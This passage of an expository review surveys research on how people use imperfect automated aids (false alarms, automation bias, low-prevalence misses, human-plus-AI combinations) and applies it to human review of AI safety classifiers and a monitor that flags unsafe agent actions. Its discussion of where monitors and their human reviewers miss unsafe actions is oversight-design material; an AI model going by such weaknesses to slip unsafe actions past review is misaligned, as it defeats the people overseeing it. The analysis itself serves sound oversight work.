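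The automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two ways to use such an aid badly. As Bartlett and McCarley summarise them, misuse is acting on the aid's judgements uncritically, and disuse is disregarding or underweighting them. A reviewer who bans every account that a classifier flags, without reading the messages, is misusing it. Closing the flags unread is probably disuse, unless the classifier is so poor that its flags aren't worth reading.

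### Compliance and reliance

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Joachim Meyer separated trust in an alarm into two parts, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert.

People should trust an alarm less as false alarms increase, because a smaller share of alarms is then right. Misses should instead lower their trust in silence, since each miss is a silence that was wrong. Only 7% of the flags from the agent monitor in the earlier sections are right, but its 100 false alarms are no reason to distrust its silences, of which only 1 in 5,000 is wrong.

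Lowering an alarm's threshold should therefore weaken compliance and strengthen reliance. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots, 12 of them in the first experiment, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. The display had an alert that was right about 75% of the time. Over 80 aircraft, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second, where its threshold was lower. The lower threshold reduced the share of alarms that were right from 78% to 72% and raised the share of silences that were right from 71% to 82%.

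With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less (the cry-wolf effect), but they did better at the flying task and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses can do serious harm. The evidence is limited, because the two thresholds were tested in separate experiments and more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts. A pilot who hears 16 false alarms among 58 alerts is in a very different position from a reviewer who gets 100 among 108.

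Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and misses reduce only reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). Students flew a simulated aircraft with one of two aids, both right 60% of the time. One aid caught every real event but also sounded on 80% of the uneventful occasions. The other never raised a false alarm but caught only 20% of the real events. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

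The noisy aid was always right when it stayed silent, so the students who stopped trusting its silences lost the most useful information it gave. Its alarms were weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. People apparently form a general opinion of an aid as well as separate opinions of its alarms and its silences, and frequent false alarms lower the general opinion. For a safety classifier, this would mean that a false alarm wastes both the minute it takes to dismiss and the effort it leads reviewers to spend on cases that the classifier has rightly passed.

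Other experiments leave the strength of this effect uncertain. In an earlier drone experiment, Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, gave people a 95%-reliable aid for a simulated baggage search and found no evidence that its false alarms hurt their performance more than its misses did. People may have too little reason to distrust an aid that makes few errors of either kind.

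### A crossover at 70%

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. The comparisons came from 20 studies according to the paper's abstract, but only 16 studies met the criteria according to a later review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending mainly on whether the aid had made performance significantly worse or better. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to make performance worse than better.

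The FAA's review, by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more strictly. It dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because they had no proper comparison between a particular aid and no aid, and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. It also replaced the scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average results in units of their spread. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The fitted line was

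effect of the aid = 7.11 × share of correct judgements − 4.64

The fitted line puts the benefit of an aid at zero when the aid is right 65% of the time. To estimate the uncertainty in this crossover point, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. The middle 95% of the crossovers ran from 39% to 72%. That range is too wide to be of much use to a buyer, who still can't tell whether an aid that is right half the time helps or harms.

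The individual comparisons explain the width. Rein and colleagues list these among others:

| Task and users | Aid correct | Hit rate | Flags that are right | Effect of the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, students, noisy aid | 60% | 100% | 56% | −2.2 and −2.4 |
| Flight, students, aid prone to misses | 60% | 20% | 100% | −1.0 and +0.4 |
| Drone operation, pilots and students, noisy aid | 64% | 94% | 67% | −0.8 and −0.4 |
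| Artificial visual search | 67% | not known | not known | +3.2 and +2.9 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | 67% | 100% | +0.1 |
| Artificial visual search, students | 75% | 75% | 23% | +1.8 and +1.0 |
| Drone operation, pilots and students | 80% | 89% | 89% | −0.3 and 0.0 |
| Artificial detection, students | 95% | 40% | 40% | +0.5 and +0.4 |

Where two effects appear, the experiment measured performance in two ways or tested two displays. Aids that were right about two-thirds of the time ranged from harmful to extremely helpful. People in one search task benefited greatly from an aid whose flags were right only 23% of the time, while drone operators gained nothing from one whose flags were right 89% of the time.

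Rein and colleagues also looked for a crossover in the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the positive predictive value, but found no reliable relation between any of them and how much an aid helped. Aids with more false alarms at first seemed to help less, but that trend reversed when the researchers removed four extreme results. Error rates may still matter, since a dozen studies that differ in task, users and workload are too few to isolate the effect of one rate.

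The crossover depends on very little data. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people worse, and the same research group ran both, using similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies have no crossover, because people did at least as well with every aid tested as without one.

### How to pass or fail the same detector

The FAA wanted a threshold for judging a particular detector, its Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Controllers had complained about its false alerts. Engineers had tested it on recorded traffic over Washington, altered to contain more conflicts. They counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other as a case, and every pair that came within 5 miles and 1,000 feet as a conflict.

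At its best settings, the probe classified 96% of these pairs correctly, well above either crossover. But in most of those cases it correctly did not alert to aircraft that no controller would have worried about. Excluding all correct non-alerts, the probe was right 19% of the time, below even the bottom of the FAA's interval. The same two figures were 97% and 33% under a graded definition of a conflict, and 95% and 24% for traffic over Chicago.

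A maker of AI monitors has the same freedom to choose what to count. The agent monitor is right on 99% of its 10,000 actions, but without its 9,890 correct passes it is right on 8 of 110, or 7%. Adding thousands of trivial actions to the test, such as listing the files in a folder, would raise the first figure further without making the monitor more useful. Rein and colleagues propose that a silence should count only to the extent that the controller learns something from it. Some of the earlier experiments counted no correct silences, while in others these made up as much as 95% of events, so the 65% and 70% figures average different quantities.

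In the last row of the table, for example, the aid was right 95% of the time but caught only 40% of the targets. The row's figures imply that about 4% of events were targets, so an aid that never signaled a target would have been right 96% of the time. People still did better with the aid than without it.

The FAA then tried to measure the threshold directly. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, brought eight working controllers, with an average of 26 years' experience, into a simulator for four days. They planned to vary the probe's reliability and see where it stopped helping, but set-up errors kept the relevant settings fixed, and the controllers mostly worked with an unreliable version. Even so, an alert on the main radar display more than halved the average time a controller took to correct a poor altitude instruction. However,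 observers noticed that controllers reacted to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves. The trial didn't find a threshold, but it is evidence against rejecting every aid that produces many nuisance alerts.

### Why people depend on aids that make them worse

Someone with a poor aid could ignore it and do as well as someone with none, but the students and drone operators at the top of the table did worse than people with no aid. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

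The most likely reason is that checking takes attention people need for other tasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared four groups who flew a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and monitoring the drone's gauges. One group had no aid for the gauges, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, since a pilot who relies on the aid's silence will look at the gauges less. The results fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance.

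Sorting Rein and colleagues' list by workload supports this explanation. In 19 of the 34 comparisons, the aided task was the only task, and the aid improved performance in all 19. In another 12, the aided task was a side task, and these include all nine losses. People with only one task tend to check the raw evidence anyway, so a bad aid does little damage, but busy people stop checking once the aid appears to be doing it for them. The pattern is only suggestive, because all nine losses come from the two studies by one group, and the aids in those studies were right at most 80% of the time.

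If the explanation is correct, the same classifier could help one reviewer and harm another. A moderator who only reads flagged conversations resembles the baggage searcher, and a programmer who approves an agent's commands while writing other code is closer to the drone pilot.

### Why people underuse good ones

When people have one task and an excellent aid, they make the opposite error. Bartlett and McCarley compared people with ideal ways of combining two judgements, as described above, and found that they performed close to the least efficient rules. In the first of these experiments, 40 adults recruited at an Australian university judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots. The task was hard because the more common colour made up only about 52% of the dots. The aid was right 93% of the time.

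A hypothetical participant who is right 80% of the time alone would reach about 95.5% by combining their own judgment with the aid's in the best possible way. Always following the aid would give 93%. Flipping a coin at each disagreement would give 86.5%, which is better than working alone but loses about half of what the aid could add. People who perform near 86.5% with the aid would do better still if they always followed it.

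In the dot task, people who overruled the aid were usually wrong. This undermines a common defence of human review, that a person who can overrule a good classifier must improve on it. But the person and the aid used the same image in that task, and always following the aid would be poor advice where a person has information that the aid lacks.

Bartlett and McCarley found that people performed similarly whether the aid gave them a yes or no or showed its score or confidence, although information theory suggests that the extra detail should help. Bartlett's thesis also tested raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people remained highly inefficient with all of them. Pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study likewise gained nothing overall from an alert with a middle level for uncertain cases. Ordinary users may therefore do no better with a score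 than with a yes or no, even when an ideal user would. However, Bartlett and McCarley cite several older experiments in which graded alerts did help, so the format may matter in some tasks.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference paper on a similar task, reports that people used an automated aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgements. The reason is less certain. People lower their threshold after an aid's "yes" and raise it after a "no", but by less than they should. Bartlett and McCarley caution that someone who ignores the aid on some trials and obeys it on others would produce the same pattern. Wickens and Colcombe also mention evidence that obvious mistakes change how much people depend on an aid. A classifier that blocks a harmless recipe could therefore lose more trust than one that misjudges a hard case, though blocking the recipe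 may be weak evidence of how the classifier performs on hard cases.

In Bartlett's last study, people came closest to ideal use of the aid when it was right only 60% of the time. It is best to almost ignore an aid that poor, and people who give every aid too little weight will nearly do so anyway, so they came close to the ideal without having become better at combining evidence.

### Automation bias

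Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes this usual definition, which comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. The term covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows an aid's wrong instruction. Excessive reliance leads to omission errors, and excessive compliance leads to commission errors.

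Linda Skitka asked in *Automation*, a report for NASA, whether people are less vigilant when a machine helps them. The best-known test is an experiment she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Students worked in a flight simulator, some with an aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and some without. The aid announced 94% of the events that needed a response, and 94% of its announcements were right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even though reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

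An aid may cause such errors without being harmful overall. Rein and colleagues could use only one comparison from this experiment, and they estimated an effect of zero, though from incomplete figures. A person with an aid may do worse on the few cases where it is wrong, which are the main focus of studies of automation bias, but better on the many where it is right. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled experiments on medical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. To judge an aid, we would also need to know how often its advice was wrong and how much its right advice helped.

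*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that making an aid more accurate reduces its errors but can make people less able to catch the ones that remain. Whether more errors get through overall depends on the size of each effect. Suppose an aid misses 10% of dangerous cases and its user catches half of those, so 5% get through. If a better aid misses 2% and the user stops checking altogether, only 2% get through.

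Researchers have tried several ways to keep users alert. *Check the box!*, another article on hiring software, reviews flight-simulator studies in which holding people responsible for their accuracy reduced the bias, as did telling them about it and urging them to verify. Adding a second crew member didn't help, because crews accepted the same errors as individuals. The article on prescribing, however, lists training, prompts to verify and practice with failures among measures that have had little success. It also describes people who opened the information that showed the aid was wrong and still followed the aid. A log showing that a reviewer opened a flagged conversation is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer considered its contents.

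### Experiments with AI aids

Most of these experiments used aids with scripted errors. Researchers have recently tested whether people treat AI advice differently, and so far have found the same bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes the study with the clearest figures. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

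| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show whether the aid did net harm. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 70% of mammograms correctly without any suggestion. The table implies a score of about 62% with the aid over the 40 later mammograms. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, and the radiologist had reacted to them in the same way, the score would have been about 77%. For this radiologist, the aid would help only if fewer than about 16% of its suggestions were wrong.

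This is another crossover, at 84% correct, and it changes with the unaided score. For a radiologist who scored 60% alone, the aid would help if it was right at least about two-thirds of the time. A fixed threshold such as 70% doesn't account for the person's own ability.

Language models may make the problem worse, because they can explain a wrong verdict fluently. The 2026 review calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is evidence, though, that automation bias extends to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

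People who use AI classifiers to grade text often have no independent way to check the result. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) studies teachers who are told that a detector puts a paper's AI content at 7% or 87%. The teachers can't see how the student wrote the paper, and the article suggests that a precise-looking number may anchor their judgement before they read the paper closely. A reviewer of flagged chats, who must infer a stranger's intentions from a transcript, would be open to the same influence. Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion would avoid the anchoring but require more reading.

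### Students, short sessions and frequent events

Most participants in these experiments were new to the task, and Rein and colleagues suspect that this makes the aids look more helpful than they would be to experts. A novice searching for artificial targets performs poorly at first and has much to gain, while an experienced controller already performs well and could do worse when interrupted by an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time. The certified controllers in the table did gain slightly from a 67%-reliable aid, but there is too little evidence from professionals to say whether that is typical. Training could make an aid more useful, since people who know when it tends to fail are better able to discount it.

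An experiment lasting an hour or a few days can't measure how trust changes over months. Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment took about 45 minutes, and Wickens and Colcombe's took three hours. Volunteers in a short session don't have time to see an aid be right a thousand times in a row, to lose the skill of doing the job alone, or to learn from colleagues which alerts everybody ignores. They also lose nothing when they make mistakes. These differences from real work could bias the results in either direction, so a laboratory effect is better evidence that a problem can occur than of how large it will be at work.

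Both reviews of the crossover also included only experiments in which users could see all the evidence the aid used and knew the aid could be wrong. Their scope therefore doesn't cover an AI monitor that reads more actions than any team could, because without the monitor nobody would look at most of the evidence.

Researchers have to make dangerous events common to collect enough errors in an hour-long session. In the student flight experiment, a real event occurred on half of all occasions. Unsafe cases are much rarer in practice, and rarity alone changes how people search.

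### Missing what is rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured the low prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when it is rare, in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper, searchers missed a target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. Both conditions had the same kind of people and targets.

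Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers who meet few targets become much more reluctant to say that one is present, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, which corresponds to raising a classifier's threshold. Their ability to tell targets from other things, measured by d-prime, didn't change reliably. For a searcher with a d-prime of 3, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% goes with a fall in false alarms from about 6% to less than 1%.

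When targets are rare, raising the threshold for reporting one can be right under the break-even condition, and it reduces total errors. It becomes dangerous when a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase, because people's reluctance to report a target seems to come from habit and expectation rather than from weighing the harms.

Expertise gives little protection. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to the effect.

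The effect may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right, which few reviewers do. Small studies also reported more extreme effects than large ones, so journals may have favoured striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. On the other hand, the effect grows as targets become rarer, and most experiments made targets appear in 2% to 5% of images, which is more often than one unsafe action in 1,000.

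Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which participants widened a category as its members became scarce. People searching for hidden objects don't reliably do this. Reviewers who decide whether an answer counts as harmful are doing something closer to sorting, so they might begin to call milder answers harmful as a model gives fewer harmful ones. An LLM judge checked against their labels would then appear to miss more harmful answers than before, even though the judge had not changed.

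Attempts to correct the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe's group tried having two people search together, forcing slower answers and several other changes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they lower the searcher's threshold for reporting a target without improving the ability to tell targets from other items.

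A classifier could address the cause more directly by changing how often a reviewer sees a real case. Someone who reads all of the agent's actions sees one unsafe action per 1,000, while someone who reads only the monitor's flags sees one per 13 or 14 flags. If the laboratory results carry over, the second reviewer should be less likely to dismiss a dangerous action as harmless. But that reviewer still sees 12 or 13 false alarms for each real case, and the cry-wolf effect would make them more likely to dismiss flags. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

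## Experiments comparing people alone, machines alone and the two together

Most experiments on alarms and aids compare people who have an aid with people who don't, and don't test the aid on its own. Anyone who assigns a person and a classifier to the same case has to decide whose judgment is final when they disagree, and the right choice depends on how well each performs alone.

### Experts against formulas

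In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as which students would do well or which prisoners would offend again. The experts weighed the facts in their heads, which Meehl called clinical judgement, while the formulas combined them by a fixed rule, which he called statistical. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in almost every study.

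Later reviews with more data found the same, although the average gap is modest. William Grove and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. The formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and put the formulas' advantage at 13% in the most rigorous studies. The record is less one-sided in medical diagnosis, where prediction rules have rarely beaten doctors outright. The differences between the rules and the doctors probably come from different thresholds for calling a patient ill.

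The formulas can be crude. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared human judges with formulas whose weights weren't fitted to the outcome. Some formulas gave every fact the same weight, and others used random weights but counted each fact in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

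| Task and judges | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, 80 students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, 41 students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
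| Later faculty ratings, an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A formula built to imitate the judges did better than the judges because it applied the same policy every time. Formulas with random weights did about as well, so the judges' particular weights probably contributed little.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and recording the facts that matter but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. Similarly, a company's reviewers of flagged conversations could record whether a message names a target, a date or a weapon, and a fixed rule could turn their answers into a decision.

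### The broken leg

Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same recorded facts. But a person may have information that the formula doesn't use. In the standard example, from Meehl, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. In AI monitoring, a reviewer might know that an alarming command to delete a database applies only to a test copy.

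The objection is sound, but people may also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and in 10 of the 100 errors a person knows a decisive fact. If the person overrules the formula only in those 10 cases, the score rises to 910. If they also overrule it in 90 ordinary cases, they will reverse about 82 right predictions and correct about 8 wrong ones, and the score will fall to 836. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overruling helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

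Studies of real overrides suggest that people overrule formulas and tests too often. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula made more harmful changes than helpful ones. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that used a test to rank job applicants, and found that managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

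### A hundred experiments with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, did the largest review of such comparisons for the AI systems of that time. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and found 106 of them in 74 papers. Many experiments tested several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes. These are expressed as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

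| The combination compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
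| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so where the AI was better alone, people could have avoided the loss by always accepting its answer. That loss therefore adds to the evidence on overrides. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when labelling an output safe or unsafe.

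Neither explanations of the AI's answer nor confidence scores made a significant difference, although researchers had studied both extensively. In the dot experiments described above, people likewise did no better with an aid's score than with its yes-or-no answer.

An average of −0.23 predicts little about any particular classifier, because the results varied enormously. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to something other than sampling error. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since less precise experiments reported larger gains, which is often a sign that journals have favoured positive results. They found no such pattern in the loss relative to the better of the person and the machine alone. That comparison is slightly too strict, because chance affects which of the two has the higher average in an experiment, and an organisation has to choose between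 them before it knows the result.

### Hotel reviews and birds

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the contrast. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had people detect fake hotel reviews and classify bird images with the help of an AI system. The interface and the pool of participants were the same in both tasks, and so was the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues give these results:

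| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding people to the AI reduced correct answers by a net 4 per 100 reviews but increased them by a net 17 per 100 birds, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, but the experiments didn't test this hypothesis separately.

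If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. In principle, combining them could therefore improve on the better partner by about 14 or 15 points in either task. But much of that potential in the hotel task was luck, because people who are right 55% of the time on a two-way choice are barely better than guessing. Random guesses would also be right on half of the AI's errors, but nobody could tell which half, whereas people who recognise a bird usually know that they recognise it.

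Cabrera and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people how well an AI does on particular kinds of case. Across three tasks and 225 participants, these descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice more of the AI's failures and by leading them to follow it more where it was more accurate than they were. A reviewer might similarly gain more from knowing that a classifier often flags harmless questions about advanced chemistry than from seeing its confidence in each flag.

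### Newer AI systems

The studies in the 2024 review appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they give no direct evidence about later AI systems. Results may already have been changing within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain from combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two working alone.

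In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, select and read experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agents included 420 peer-reviewed papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual ones, but it remains statistically significant.

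In this analysis, unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Results were also better, by both measures, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Neither finding proves a cause, because experiments that share one feature often share others. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of features they examined, and they checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

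If the pattern from 2024 still holds, better AI will make human review harder to justify on average performance. Each time an AI system overtakes people at a decision task, the task moves from the group where combining the two gained 0.46 to the group where it lost 0.54. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, except for deliberately designed collaborations. A company still needs to find out which group its task belongs to. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro notes that organisations tend to overestimate their existing systems. A randomised comparison of people alone, the AI alone and the two together would correct that.

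### Aversion and appreciation

People sometimes reject the more accurate method. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital stopped using a formula that distinguished psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, gave the usual name to people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the person. In a later study by the same researchers, many more people chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

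Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals who forecast for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

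The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the model fail and Logg's mostly had not. Someone who reviews the flags of the agent monitor from the earlier sections sees mostly false alarms and never its correct passes, so they may trust it too little. A manager who knows only that the monitor is 99% accurate sees none of its errors and may trust it too much. Neither experiment tested people in these roles.

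### Rare cases and unequal harms

The experiments in the 2024 review often measured overall accuracy, which treats all errors as equally bad. A referee objected to this in comments on an earlier draft, which are published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors, and that a measure of average performance can't show whether people prevent them. The final paper accepts that this may be a reason to keep people involved even where the AI is more accurate, and recommends measures that weight errors by their consequences.

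The agent monitor shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose again that one reviewer can only release flagged actions, and recognises 90% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. Another reviewer reads every action and can only block more of them. The table uses false alarms as the unit for gains, as before, and leaves out the reviewers' time.

| Arrangement | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions blocked | Accuracy | Gain if a hit is worth 50 | Gain if a hit is worth 1,000 |
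|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 8 | 100 | 99.0% | 300 | 7,900 |
| Reviewer can release | 7.2 | 10 | 99.9% | 350 | 7,190 |
| Reviewer can add blocks | 9.5 | 300 | 97.0% | 175 | 9,200 |

If an experiment scored accuracy, the first reviewer would appear to improve on the monitor and the second to make it worse. But if an unsafe action is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the second reviewer improved on the monitor and the first made it worse. Overruling the monitor therefore involves two separate powers, to block what it allowed and to allow what it blocked, and a company can grant one without the other. A reviewer who can only add blocks can't let through anything that the monitor would have stopped.

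The percentage of overrides that are right is misleading for the same reason. Only 7% of the monitor's flags are correct, so a reviewer who released every flagged action would be right 93% of the time but leave the system no better protected than it was without a monitor.

The referee's argument shows that average accuracy can't settle whether to keep a human reviewer, but it doesn't show that people catch the rare, serious errors. There is reason to doubt that they do, because searchers in the low-prevalence experiments missed more targets when targets were rare. People may not help with unfamiliar cases, which the classifier wasn't trained on, either. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tried such cases in three tasks, and people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone. To decide whether to keep its reviewers, a company would have to test them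 on rare and serious cases.

### Assigning cases instead of giving advice

In nearly all of these experiments, a person saw the AI's advice on a case and then decided. The alternative is to assign some cases to the AI and others to the person. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless training could correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to both.

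Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, so there is little direct evidence on such designs. In those three, the average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is consistent with a sizeable loss or a large gain.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which Kristina Lång and colleagues first reported in 2023, was a much larger test, in breast screening, where the targets are rare. More than 80,000 women received either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which an AI's risk score sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with AI found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5 for standard screening, and needed 44% fewer readings. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the results don't separate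 the effect of assigning cases from the effect of advice. A radiologist still read every scan, whereas an AI company would probably let most actions pass without human review.

The agent monitor could sort actions by score, blocking the 13 above its strict threshold, passing everything below its lenient one, and sending the 637 or so in between to a person. If that person stopped 90% of the unsafe actions in the middle group and wrongly blocked 2% of the safe ones, the monitor and the person together would stop about 9 of the 10 unsafe actions and block about 21 safe ones. The careful reader in the earlier example also stopped nine, but had to read all 10,000 actions.

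The 90% may be optimistic, because the middle group holds the cases that the monitor found hard to classify, which may also be hard for people, and only about 1 in 140 of them is unsafe. If the reviewer stopped only half of the unsafe ones, the reviewer and monitor together would stop about 7 unsafe actions, fewer than the 8 that the monitor stops alone at its middle setting. An operator can measure the reviewer's actual rate by adding known unsafe actions to the review queue, rarely enough that the reviewer doesn't come to expect them.

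## Checks of AI safety judges against human labels

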